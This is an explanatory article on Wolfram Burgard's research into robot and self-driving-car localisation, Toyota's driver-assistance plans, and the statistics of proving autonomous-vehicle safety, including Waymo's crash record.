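# Wolfram Burgard on self-driving cars: research, safety and timeline

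## Finding a vehicle's place on a map: Burgard's work to 2012

Wolfram Burgard is a German computer scientist who works on mobile robots, especially on how they can work out where they are. According to the University of Technology Nuremberg's *Background Information*, he completed his doctorate in Bonn in 1991 and ran a robotics laboratory there from 1996. He was a professor at the University of Freiburg from June 1999 to February 2021. He also served as a vice president for automated driving at the Toyota Research Institute, and has been a founding chair at the University of Technology Nuremberg since February 2022. His own short biography, *Prof. Dr. Wolfram Burgard*, highlights four machines from the years up to 2012: two museum guides, a car that parked itself, and a robot that made its way through Freiburg like a pedestrian. Only one of them is a car, but the early work matters for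 driving because all four had to work out where they were.

Engineers grade self-driving on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance systems. The car helps with either steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2, but the human watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and can alert the human to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one district or one car park, without needing a human to take over. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person can. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are Level 4.

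A driverless car has to repeat five tasks many times a second: perceive its surroundings, locate itself, predict what other road users will do, plan a path, and follow it by steering, braking or accelerating. GPS alone is not enough for locating the car, because it can be metres out between tall buildings and fails altogether indoors. A car that knows its place on a detailed map to within a few centimetres can also use the kerbs and walls already recorded there, which its sensors would otherwise have to detect afresh. In his survey chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Burgard listed path planning, collision avoidance, localisation and map-building as key components of mobile robots and self-driving cars. He is known mainly for his work on the last two.

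### From unreliable sensors to probability

The simplest way to track a vehicle is to count the turns of its wheels and add up the distances, but the small errors from slipping and drift add up too. In the summer of 1998, Burgard and his colleagues had a robot called Minerva guide visitors round the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. Dellaert, Burgard and colleagues later replayed data from its wheels and reported, in *Using the CONDENSATION Algorithm for Robust, Vision-based Mobile Robot Localization*, that on these data alone the robot was "hopelessly lost" after 200 metres.

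Other sensors have different faults. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, which may be a wall on the map or a visitor's leg. Minerva's upward-pointing camera supplied a single brightness value, which could match many places under a museum ceiling with many lamps. The program can't locate the robot from one such reading, but it can from a long series if it doesn't settle on one position too early.

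Burgard and several other research groups therefore turned, in the mid-1990s, to methods that assign a probability to every possible position and revise it continually. Two kinds of event change the probabilities. Movement blurs them: if the robot drives a metre, each possible position shifts by about a metre, with some added uncertainty because the wheels are inexact. A sensor reading sharpens them again, by a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

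p(x | z) = p(z | x) · p(x) / p(z)

Here x is a position and z is the reading. The term p(x) is the probability of the position before the reading, and p(z | x) is the probability of getting that reading if the vehicle is at x. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(z), the overall probability of the reading, gives the new probability of the position. The division only makes the probabilities of all positions add up to one.

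Suppose a car could be at any of three places on its map, A, B or C, each with probability one third, and that only B has a pole beside it. The sensor reports a pole with probability 0.8 when there is one and, by mistake, with probability 0.1 when there is none. If it reports a pole, each place's probability is multiplied by the probability of getting that report there. This gives 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.267, for B and 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.033, for each of A and C. Dividing by the sum of the three products, 0.333, raises the probability of B to 0.8 and lowers A and C to 0.1 each. A second report of a pole gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each of the others, so the probability of B rises to 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97.

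Two mediocre readings have produced a fairly certain answer, but the arithmetic is only right if the sensor's mistakes are independent. If a parked lorry at A looks like a pole, the sensor will mistake it for one both times, and the 0.97 will be too high.

### The particle filter

A vehicle could be at any of millions of positions on a real map, facing many possible directions at each, and researchers in the 1990s needed a way to store all those probabilities. The Kalman filter, a standard tool since 1960, keeps a single bell-shaped curve around one best guess. It is fast and precise for a robot that starts from a known place, but it cannot represent two separate possibilities, such as being in one corridor or another. Burgard's earlier method divided the map into a fine grid and stored a probability for every cell. It could represent any set of probabilities, but it needed a lot of memory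 and computing time.

In 1999, *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, by Frank Dellaert, Dieter Fox, Burgard and Sebastian Thrun, replaced the grid with random guesses of the robot's position, called particles. This solution made his group well known. Particle filters dated from the 1970s, and statisticians and specialists in radar tracking and computer vision had recently rediscovered them, but using one to locate a robot was new.

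Each particle is a guess at both the robot's position and its heading. If the robot's starting position is unknown, the program scatters the particles over all the free space on the map. Then it repeats three steps.

1. Move. When the robot drives, the program shifts every particle by the measured motion plus a small random error, so the cloud spreads a little.
2. Weight. When a sensor reading arrives, the program calculates for each particle how likely that reading would be if the robot stood there. The result is the particle's weight.
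3. Resample. The program draws a new cloud of the same size from the old one, at random but in proportion to weight. Particles with a high weight turn up several times in the new cloud, and most of those with a low weight drop out.

In the example with the pole, 3,000 particles would start with about 1,000 at each place. After the first detection and a round of resampling, about 2,400 would be at B and 300 at each of the others. After the second, about 2,900 would be at B. The share of particles at each place approximates the probability given by Bayes' rule, and nearly all the computation ends up being spent on the place where the vehicle probably is.

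Burgard and his co-authors tested this on recordings from a robot called Rhino in a university corridor in Bonn, starting with 20,000 particles and no information about the robot's position. The corridor was symmetrical, and after a short drive the particles had gathered in two clusters, one at the true position and one at its mirror image. The false cluster disappeared only after Rhino entered a room that differed from its counterpart. A Kalman filter would have had to pick one of the two positions at the start. In a second test, on data from Minerva, the program tracked the robot for 75 minutes and more than 2,200 metres without losing it. The museum had no visitors during that run, which made tracking much easier than on a working day.

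Fox, Burgard and colleagues (1999), in *Monte Carlo Localization*, compared the memory and computing time needed by the particle method and the older grid method. A fairly coarse grid, with cells of 20 centimetres, took ten times as much memory as 5,000 particles. While the robot was still lost, the grid method needed up to two minutes to process one laser scan, and the particle method needed less than three seconds. Using more than about 5,000 particles reduced accuracy, because the computer fell behind and had to skip readings.

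A more awkward weakness is that if no particle happens to lie near the true position, resampling cannot create one there, and the program may keep assigning high probability to a wrong position. Fox and colleagues therefore added a few random particles at every round, which gave a lost robot some chance of recovering its position.

All this requires a map. A surveyor can draw one, but it is usually quicker to drive the robot around and have it compute the map from its own readings. The difficulty is that the program needs the robot's position to place a wall on the map, but needs the map to work out the position. Roboticists call the joint task simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The version that Burgard's group used for its larger machines represents the drive as a chain of positions joined by measured distances and turns. When the vehicle returns to a place, the program links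 the two visits and shifts the whole chain until all the measurements agree as closely as possible. This spreads the accumulated error over the loop and largely removes it.

### A car in a parking structure

A multi-storey car park is an obvious place to test a car that must navigate without GPS. *Autonomous Driving in a Multi-level Parking Structure* (Kümmerle, Hähnel and colleagues, 2009), which Burgard and Thrun co-wrote, describes such a test with a converted Volkswagen Passat estate from Thrun's group at Stanford. The car's software came from the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars in city traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA had staged. The fullest account is in *State Estimation and Optimization for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kümmerle, 2013), a doctoral thesis that Burgard supervised.

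First the team drove the car for about seven kilometres through the garage and its surroundings, while a spinning laser scanner on the roof recorded more than 15,000 three-dimensional scans. A flat map cannot represent the garage's four stacked decks, so the team used a grid of 20-centimetre squares, each of which could hold several surfaces at different heights. This reduced about 4 gigabytes of raw data to 120 megabytes, which Kümmerle suggested was small enough for a garage to send to an arriving car.

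The car used 1,000 particles to estimate its position. GPS gave the starting position outside. Inside, the program moved the particles using measurements from an inertial unit, which tracks acceleration and rotation, then weighted each particle by how closely the laser readings fell on mapped walls and other obstacles. Without GPS, the car's expensive commercial navigation system drifted so far that, from the third level on, it placed the car outside the building. The particle filter kept track of the car's position in all the test drives, although some of the cars parked there during the mapping had left and others had arrived.

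In the final experiment the Passat drove itself from near the entrance to a parking space on the top level. It covered 375 metres in 3 minutes and 26 seconds and never went faster than 9.5 kilometres an hour. The drive showed that the mapping, localisation and planning worked together, but a single success can't show how often they would fail.

Other engineers objected mainly to the hardware. *Towards Autonomous Driving in a Parking Garage* (2013) credited the system with a position error of only 0.1 metres but judged it unsuitable for common vehicles. The Passat carried five laser systems and five radars, though the experiment used only three of the laser scanners, so the full list overstates what the method needed. Still, *Toward Automated Driving in Cities using Close-to-Market Sensors* objected to the hardware of that period's research cars in general, because their sensors cost far too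 much for series production.

### Obelix in Freiburg

The second system, Obelix, moved more slowly and in a much less orderly place. It was a robot about as tall as a person, with a top speed of one metre per second. It came out of a project on robotic pedestrian assistants that received more than €6 million in European funding. On 21 August 2012 it travelled from Freiburg's engineering campus to the Bertoldsbrunnen, a fountain in the middle of the old town, surrounded by journalists and onlookers. The Local reported in *Robot can do shopping* (2012) that three students walked along with it and did not have to step in.

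*A Navigation System for Robots Operating in Crowded Urban Environments*, by Kümmerle, Ruhnke and colleagues, describes Obelix and its less publicised trips. To make the map, the team steered the robot by joystick along 7.4 kilometres of streets and paths, which took about three hours. A single detailed map of a city would have filled the computer's memory, so the program switched between local maps of 40 by 40 metres. Localisation again used 1,000 particles. Much of the remaining effort went into handling the ground surface. Obelix could climb a step of only three centimetres, so one laser pointed steeply downwards to find kerbs. SICK's *World first robot Obelix moves through Freiburg autonomously* adds that this laser also detected the small water channels along Freiburg's streets. Lawns were a hazard because the robot's small wheels sank in. Gutters and manhole covers could look like holes,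 even though they were safe to cross, because some of the laser beams passed through the gaps.

On six long trips between the campus and the centre, about 20 kilometres in all, people had to intervene three times. The first time, Obelix got stuck at a small bump. Another time, the team stopped it in front of an obstacle they thought its sensors could not detect. The other intervention followed a localisation failure. The robot had been driving for 200 metres through a dense crowd in an open area where the map showed little but tree trunks, and nearly all its laser beams were hitting people. Its position estimate slipped by about two metres, it could not find the lowered kerb after crossing a street, and it stopped until somebody corrected its position. The estimate stayed correct throughout a 3.5-kilometre night-time run over a similar route with few people about.

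About one intervention every seven kilometres was respectable for a research robot in 2012, but far too frequent for a vehicle with nobody watching. The figure also leaves out the hardest part of the route, the road crossings. Kümmerle and colleagues call these, and any meeting with fast cars, the most critical aspect of the whole task, and say they would have needed sensors with a far longer range to handle it. Instead, they marked the crossings on the map by hand and programmed Obelix to ask a human for permission before crossing.

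### What carries over to cars

Nothing in the localisation method depends on the size of the vehicle, and the Passat and Obelix ran the same filter with different sensors and different kinds of map. How widely the car industry adopted the method is harder to establish. The University of Freiburg's *Humans learn* (2017) reports that many car companies and suppliers use Burgard's algorithms in developing self-driving vehicles, and quotes him as calling his group's methods "still the gold standard today". The article names no supplier or product, and mentions Google's car only as one that finds its way with the same kind of maps.

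There is stronger outside evidence for Burgard's influence on the field than for the use of his algorithms in particular cars. In May 2025 the robotics society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, gave him its Pioneer Award for work that included probabilistic state estimation, which covers methods such as the particle filter. The University of Technology Nuremberg (2025), his present employer, said this work advances autonomous vehicles. His co-authors' careers connect him more directly to self-driving cars. Thrun went on to found Google's self-driving car project, and Dmitri Dolgov, another co-author on the parking-structure paper, later became co-chief executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project. So people who knew these methods first-hand built one of the leading systems, though it is unclear how much of the 1999 algorithm remains in it. In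 2013, Kümmerle described the commercial self-driving systems of the day as still relying heavily on GPS.

The Passat's low-speed results do not carry over to higher speeds. If a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in less than 2 metres from the Passat's 9.5 kilometres an hour. It needs about 21 metres from 50 kilometres an hour and about 69 from 100. The scanner on the Passat's roof had a range of about 60 metres, so at 100 kilometres an hour the car could not have stopped in time for an obstacle first detected at that range.

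Errors can also be more dangerous in a car. Obelix could respond to almost any difficulty by stopping, which is safe on a pavement but can be dangerous on a motorway. Its two-metre error in the crowd delayed it at a kerb, whereas the same error would put a car partly into the next lane, possibly against oncoming traffic. In 2022, Burgard named self-driving cars among the systems whose mistakes "might substantially harm a person".

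## Learning to see and helping the driver: Freiburg and Toyota, 2013 to 2021

A map records a place as it was on the day of the survey, but the place keeps changing. This usually caused few problems in the car park and in central Freiburg, because the walls stayed in place when parked cars and pedestrians moved. A forest path has no walls, and leaves, snow or low sun can make the same bend look like a different place.

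In 2010 the European Research Council awarded Burgard €2.5 million over five years for LiveNav, a project on more reliable robot navigation. He chose forest paths for the project and wanted a robot to find its own way around the Schauinsland, a mountain just outside Freiburg. In 2015, according to the University of Freiburg, an off-road robot drove itself from the car park at the upper cable-car station to the observation tower on the summit.

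The robot relied on thousands of photographs of the route, which the team had taken in different seasons, at different times of day and from different angles. It still kept getting lost. Each time, the team worked out where and why it had gone wrong, then added the missing photographs. Burgard gave the example of a spot that had no winter photograph.

This is a sensible fix, but it is made only after a failure, and the number of pictures grows quickly. Four seasons, three kinds of light and two directions of travel make 24 views of every spot, and a storm that brings down half the trees may leave none that match. A research team can keep adding pictures for one mountain path but could hardly do so for a country's roads.

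In 2017 Burgard's long-term aim was for machines to learn to navigate without maps, using deep learning to turn sensor readings directly into actions. The university's profile of him said that he and his team "still have a long way to go".

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers feed it many examples with known answers, measure how far its outputs are from those answers, and have a program repeatedly adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Engineers don't have to write a description of a cyclist for the network, but people usually have to supply the correct answers for the examples. In an interview with Scherger (2019) in *At the Top Level*, Burgard said that deep learning had brought a "quantum leap" in perception and navigation, which are especially important for driverless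 cars. He also said it was attracting "quite a lot of hype".

### Deciding when to cross a road

In 2012 Obelix had to ask a human for permission at every road crossing. In *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing*, Radwan, Burgard and Valada (2018) tried to have the robot judge for itself when to cross. The hard part, for a car as well as a pavement robot, is predicting where everyone else will be in a few seconds.

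They decided against writing rules by hand because there would be too many. For example, cars should give way at a zebra crossing but not where a side street meets a main road. A traffic island lets a pedestrian cross one half of the road at a time. An ambulance may come through when the pedestrian light is green. Customs also differ between cities, so somebody would have to keep revising the rules.

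Obelix collected the data itself while standing at junctions in Freiburg, using a laser scanner and radars to track passing cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The first ten recordings, made over two weeks, contained roughly 2,000 tracked road users. The team later added eight recordings from other junctions, and people marked by hand when it was safe to cross. The team trained the crossing system on the first ten recordings and tested it on the other eight.

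The system has two networks. One classifies the traffic light from the camera image. The other receives the position, speed and heading of every tracked road user over the previous five seconds and predicts the same quantities for the next five. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time. Because the second network processes all the road users together, it can learn that one pedestrian will step aside for another, and no programmer has to define who influences whom.

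The movement network does not predict a single point for each road user. It gives a bell-shaped curve, with a most likely position μ and a spread σ. For a position x along one line, the training penalty is, leaving out a constant,

(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

Suppose the network predicts that a car will be 20 metres away and it turns out to be 22 metres away. The penalty is about 7.3 with a spread of half a metre and about 1.2 with a spread of two metres. If the car had been at exactly 20 metres, the half-metre spread would have had the lower penalty. Training therefore pushes the spread towards the size of the network's actual errors. Radwan and colleagues passed these spreads on to the part of the system that decides whether to cross, so that uncertain predictions would count for less.

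On the Freiburg recordings, the predicted positions were off by 0.20 metres on average, compared with 0.32 metres for an older type of standard network. The results for the crossing decision are more informative because the team also tested simpler versions of the system.

| Basis for the decision | "Safe" verdicts that were right | Safe intervals recognised | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
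| Traffic light only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 54.6% |
| Traffic light, assuming everyone keeps the same speed | 64.1% | 73.7% | 69.6% |
| The group's 2017 method, using tracked movements | 78.8% | 60.7% | 75.4% |
| Predicted movements only | 87.8% | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Predicted movements and traffic light | 91.9% | 82.3% | 86.2% |

The traffic light alone was little better than chance, partly because many crossings have none. Most of the gain came from predicting movement. Adding the light to those predictions barely changed the overall score, but it cut wrong "safe" verdicts from about 12 in 100 to 8. The robot would also have waited needlessly more often, which is a reasonable trade-off because a wrong "safe" verdict is more dangerous than an unnecessary wait.

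Still, about one in twelve "safe" predictions was wrong. The team then took Obelix to a busy junction with fast traffic and a tram line, which the system had never encountered in training or testing. About one in seven "safe" predictions was wrong there, and the traffic-light network was right only 78.5% of the time. A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a collision, since drivers can brake, but a robot with these error rates could not safely cross roads on its own.

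The traffic-light network mistook a car's brake lights for a red signal in one picture, and the red and white pattern on a pole misled it in another. In one recording the system advised against crossing because a car was approaching, but the car was on the far side of a traffic island. The system had no information about the layout of the junction. A map would have helped, although Burgard had spoken a year earlier of navigating without maps. Radwan and colleagues in his group suggested giving the system such information, for instance by having it learn a map of the obstacles around it.

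His later work still used maps but tried to make them easier to produce. A lane map shows where each lane runs and which others it leads to, and people draw and update such maps slowly by hand. Büchner, Zürn and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Aggregating Lane Graphs for Urban Automated Driving*, trained a network to derive them from aerial photographs, using a dataset with about 5,000 kilometres of lanes in six American cities. It did poorly at roundabouts and large junctions. Labelling is another bottleneck, because a network that learns to classify every pixel of an image as road, car or person, for example, normally needs many images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. Vödisch, Petek and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Foundation is Worth Many Labels*, started from a network that had already learned from unlabelled pictures, and needed only ten labelled street scenes, which one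 person could label in about a day and a half. Their model scored 63.3 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 82.9 for a model trained on the full labelled set.

### Chauffeur and Guardian

By June 2019 Burgard had a second job, as Vice President for Automated Driving Technology at the Toyota Research Institute in Los Altos, California. Toyota had founded the institute in 2015 to work on artificial intelligence and robotics, under the American roboticist Gill Pratt. Burgard kept his Freiburg professorship. The time difference was nine hours, and he told Scherger that he managed with a lot of telephone conferences and some early mornings. He still held the Toyota post in February 2020.

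In the same interview he described Toyota as "unique" in working on more than cars that drive themselves from A to B. It was also developing systems to assist drivers in extreme situations, such as when a car starts to skid on black ice or a driver is about to crash because he or she hasn't noticed an object. "Unique" overstated the difference between his employer and other carmakers, which already sold simple answers to both problems in stability control and automatic emergency braking, but Toyota meant to take the idea further.

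Toyota (2020) set out its plans in a white paper on automated driving. The positions in it are the company's and not necessarily Burgard's. Toyota was pursuing two approaches that shared much of the same technology. Chauffeur would replace the driver, at Level 4 or 5, for people who cannot or do not want to drive. Guardian, a driver assistance system, would leave a human driving and intervene when a crash was imminent.

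Toyota compared Guardian to the controls of a modern fighter aircraft, where a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into something the aircraft can safely do. The driver would steer and brake as usual while Guardian kept the car within safe limits. Emergency braking at the time could only slow the car, but Guardian was also supposed to steer, change lanes, accelerate, and stop a frightened driver from overreacting.

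Burgard's example of black ice shows why brakes are not enough. On ice a car may slow at only about 1 metre per second squared, a seventh of the rate on a dry road. From 50 kilometres an hour it then needs about 96 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. If there is an obstacle 40 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The driver's only chance is to steer round it with what little grip the tyres have, which few drivers have practised. The unnoticed object is a simpler case, because the driver could avoid it by reacting in time.

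Toyota claimed that Guardian could save more lives sooner than Chauffeur, and there is a good argument for this. A driverless car has to handle everything on its route, including the unwritten habits people use to negotiate a narrow street. Toyota observed that many Level 4 vehicles of the time avoided this problem by operating only at low speeds, in fair weather and in light traffic. A driver-assistance system can leave the negotiating to the human. It is useful as soon as it outperforms the driver in some dangerous situations, even if it cannot complete a trip by itself.

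The two approaches would probably also face different standards. Toyota thought society might accept Chauffeur only if it were much safer than the average human driver, while people might judge Guardian by whether it did no harm, on average and as often as possible. Guardian's standard is lower but still not easy to meet, because a system that swerves for a plastic bag can cause a crash that the driver would not have had.

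Another part of the argument is that people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, a problem psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A Level 2 system requires this kind of watching because the human has to supervise it. With Guardian, the human drives and the computer, which doesn't have this problem, does the watching.

Pratt had been working on this idea since at least 2016, when he described it in a speech transcribed in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016). He contrasted two people who take turns at the controls with a parent and child who both hold the same golf club. Taking turns creates what he called the handoff problem, because the human may not be ready when the car stops driving, while acting at the same time avoids the handoff.

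His evidence came from a different field. A woman paralysed in all four limbs controlled a robotic arm through a brain implant, but the implant had deteriorated and she could not use the arm to place a cube in a box. When software inferred what she was trying to do and nudged the arm accordingly, she succeeded every time. She could not tell when the help was on, and felt throughout that she was doing the task herself.

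Pratt presented this as an advantage, but it also points to the main objection to Guardian. Drivers could start looking at their phones a little more often, either because they don't notice the help and credit their own skill, or because they notice it and come to rely on it.

How much harm extra driver errors do depends on how good the system is. If it prevents a share c of the crashes that drivers' errors would otherwise cause, and drivers make k times as many such errors as before, the number of crashes is multiplied by k × (1 − c). A system that prevents 90% of these crashes would still reduce the total unless drivers made at least ten times as many errors. One that prevents 30% would lose its whole benefit if errors rose by about 43%. The worry is therefore greatest for the early, limited versions, which were the ones Toyota hoped to sell soon. Guardian's drivers do have to steer all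 the time, which gives them less opportunity to stop paying attention than drivers whose cars steer themselves. But Guardian was still under development in 2020, so there was no crash record to settle the question.

Toyota did not keep strictly to its own reasoning either. In the same white paper, it announced Teammate, a Level 2 system for motorways planned for 2021, which would depend on the kind of monitoring that Toyota said people find hard to keep up.

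In a talk at Rice University in Houston, Burgard introduced the probabilistic approach he had worked on since the 1990s and explained how machine learning could extend it, according to *Dr. Wolfram Burgard Presents to the Ken Kennedy Institute at Rice University*, posted by the Toyota Research Institute on 27 February 2020. The street-crossing study is an example of this combination, because its network learns from data to make predictions in the form of probabilities.

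### What became of Toyota's programme

Besides Teammate, Toyota had two driverless projects planned for 2021. Its electric shuttle, the e-Palette, was to appear at the postponed Tokyo Olympics, and a small fleet of Sienna minivans with Uber's self-driving system was to start carrying passengers on Uber's network. In both, Guardian would have been a safety backup for the system doing the driving. The Uber plan did not go ahead in that form because Uber announced in December 2020 that it was selling its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora.

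Toyota's software work continued at a subsidiary now called Woven by Toyota. One of Burgard's co-authors on the 2023 paper on lane maps worked there, so he still had some contact with the company's engineers after moving to Nuremberg.

On 30 April 2025 Toyota (2025) announced a preliminary agreement to explore a collaboration with the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo (2025) said the companies aimed to develop a new platform for autonomous vehicles and to explore how Waymo's technology could improve the cars that Toyota sells to private owners. Woven by Toyota's *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025) said that the subsidiary expected to play "a key enabling role". The Decoder's *Waymo and Toyota begin exploring self-driving tech for personal vehicles* noted that the companies gave no timetable.

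The agreement did not end Toyota's own testing. In September 2026 Woven by Toyota (2026) still described Woven City, the company's purpose-built town in Japan, as its "real-world test course for mobility". In 2020 Toyota had hoped to develop a driverless car itself, as Chauffeur, but it was now also looking to a company that already had such cars on the road.

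## Proving safety and assigning responsibility: his arguments from 2019 to 2024

Whoever builds a driverless car has to show how safe it is, a problem Burgard took up in his 2022 survey chapter. The chapter opens *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which he edited with Silja Voeneky, Philipp Kellmeyer and Oliver Mueller.

Burgard starts from programs that choose their actions by maximising a score, such as a cleaning robot whose score is the cleanliness of the work surface minus a penalty for its actions. Such a robot can do better than one that imitates people, because people don't always act in the best way. But humans often cannot interpret what the system has learned, which makes it hard to verify. Makers of safety-critical systems often have to provide evidence that the control software is safe. Burgard wrote that doing this by reasoning about the program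 itself can be very difficult and is generally impossible, so they have to rely on statistics, which for self-driving cars means extensive field tests.

Engineers can prove some things about a simple program. For example, a car that brakes whenever an obstacle comes within its stopping distance will stop in time, provided it measures the distance correctly and its brakes work. Engineers have no comparable proof for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, partly because nobody can write down which combinations of a million pixels show a pedestrian. Burgard's "impossible" is therefore too strong for some parts of a car's software but fair for the car as a whole, since a proof about braking is little use if the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

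In his 2019 interview with Scherger, Burgard named reliability as the major challenge for robotics. A robot should not get things wrong 10% of the time, he said, but a success rate of 99.99% requires massive quantities of data. He was talking about warehouse robots that have to tell tennis racquets from soft toys and toothpaste. Cars need to be far more reliable, because a car that succeeded on 99.99% of its miles would fail once every 10,000 miles, whereas American drivers in 2013 averaged one reported injury every 1.3 million miles.

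### How many miles a field test needs

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate is r per mile, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with a death rate above 3/n would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of recording no deaths, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

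*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applies an equivalent formula to human driving. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

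Even a good car could easily fail this test. One with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and one ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a 74% chance. If a car's death rate were close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for them is only about 4 million miles, but the fleet would have to complete it without a reported injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

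Burgard gave no mileage in his chapter. The arithmetic supports his view that the evidence has to be statistical, but it also means field tests can't establish a low death rate before a company starts carrying passengers. The company has to rely on other evidence at first and collect the miles while in service.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has done this on a large scale. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. The human figures come from police reports and exclude motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

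The numbers of crashes below follow from its published rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

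Chance alone can't explain differences this large. Even for the most serious crashes, of which there were only about three, the 95% range is roughly 85% to 99% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

The record provides less evidence about deaths. Waymo's mileage almost matches the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

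The comparison group is another limit because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A driverless car could be safer than that average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says the mileage data needed to compare its cars with such drivers do not exist. It cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles therefore probably explain little of the difference.

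The company also has a stake in the result. But it takes its crash data from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. The strongest reasons for caution concern the conditions in which Waymo's cars drove the miles. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

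### Edge cases, updates and new cities

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's design or training data did not cover well, such as the winter view missing from the photographs on the Schauinsland. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of edge case, each of which occurs once in a billion miles and always causes a crash. Together they would cause a crash every million miles, which would soon show up in a large fleet's record. But fixing one kind after a crash would prevent only a thousandth of these crashes, and the next city might have a thousand different kinds.

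Some dangerous mistakes don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company reported no collisions, recalled the software and said it had fully deployed a fix by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked.

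After every update, it is also unclear how far the old miles still count. If a new version had driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the human rate. Most of the car's behaviour probably carries over between versions, so the earlier miles are still worth something, but the company has to show that the behaviour does carry over.

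Waymo pools all software versions in its crash record and assesses each new one separately before releasing it. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can cover situations too dangerous to stage on a road, but their accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

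At the end of his chapter, Burgard raised a related problem with what he called fleet learning, in which all the machines learn together from their users. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no system learned dangerous behaviour this way, and left the question open for research. Unlike human drivers, a thousand cars with the same software could all pick up the same bad habit overnight.

There is some evidence that Waymo's results carry over between cities. Its injury crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, although the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But none of the five gets much snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, which does, and there is little evidence in its existing record of how its cars will perform there.

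### Uncertainty and explanations

In *Interview with Roboticist Wolfram Burgard* (Tian, 2024), Burgard said that even the most advanced models would sometimes fail, so it was crucial to keep measuring how uncertain they were. He added that humans aren't especially good at this either, and again used bad weather as his example, saying that people often underestimate its risks and drive too fast.

A machine could be more consistent than a human driver. Suppose fog limits a car's sensors to 40 metres and the wet road lets it brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it takes half a second to react, it can stop within that distance from about 58 kilometres an hour, but from 80 it would need about 73 metres. A program can apply this limit every time, whereas a driver in a hurry may not. The difficulty is that the car has to detect that its view has shortened. A network can also give a wrong answer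 with high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and then its uncertainty estimate gives no warning.

In the same interview, asked about the risks of household robots whose decisions nobody can explain, Burgard called explainability an issue but said that a robot that surpassed human performance "might not need to explain its actions". When Tian asked whether this also applied to self-driving cars, Burgard did not answer directly. He said that explanations would be a significant advantage, but that people do not always explain themselves accurately, so perhaps the standard for robots need not be so high. Two years earlier he had written that the demand for explainable behaviour was high for systems such as self-driving cars.

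His suggestion has some merit. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. If driverless cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, banning them until somebody can explain every decision they make would leave more people injured. A good average safety record may well be enough to decide whether to allow a type of car on the road.

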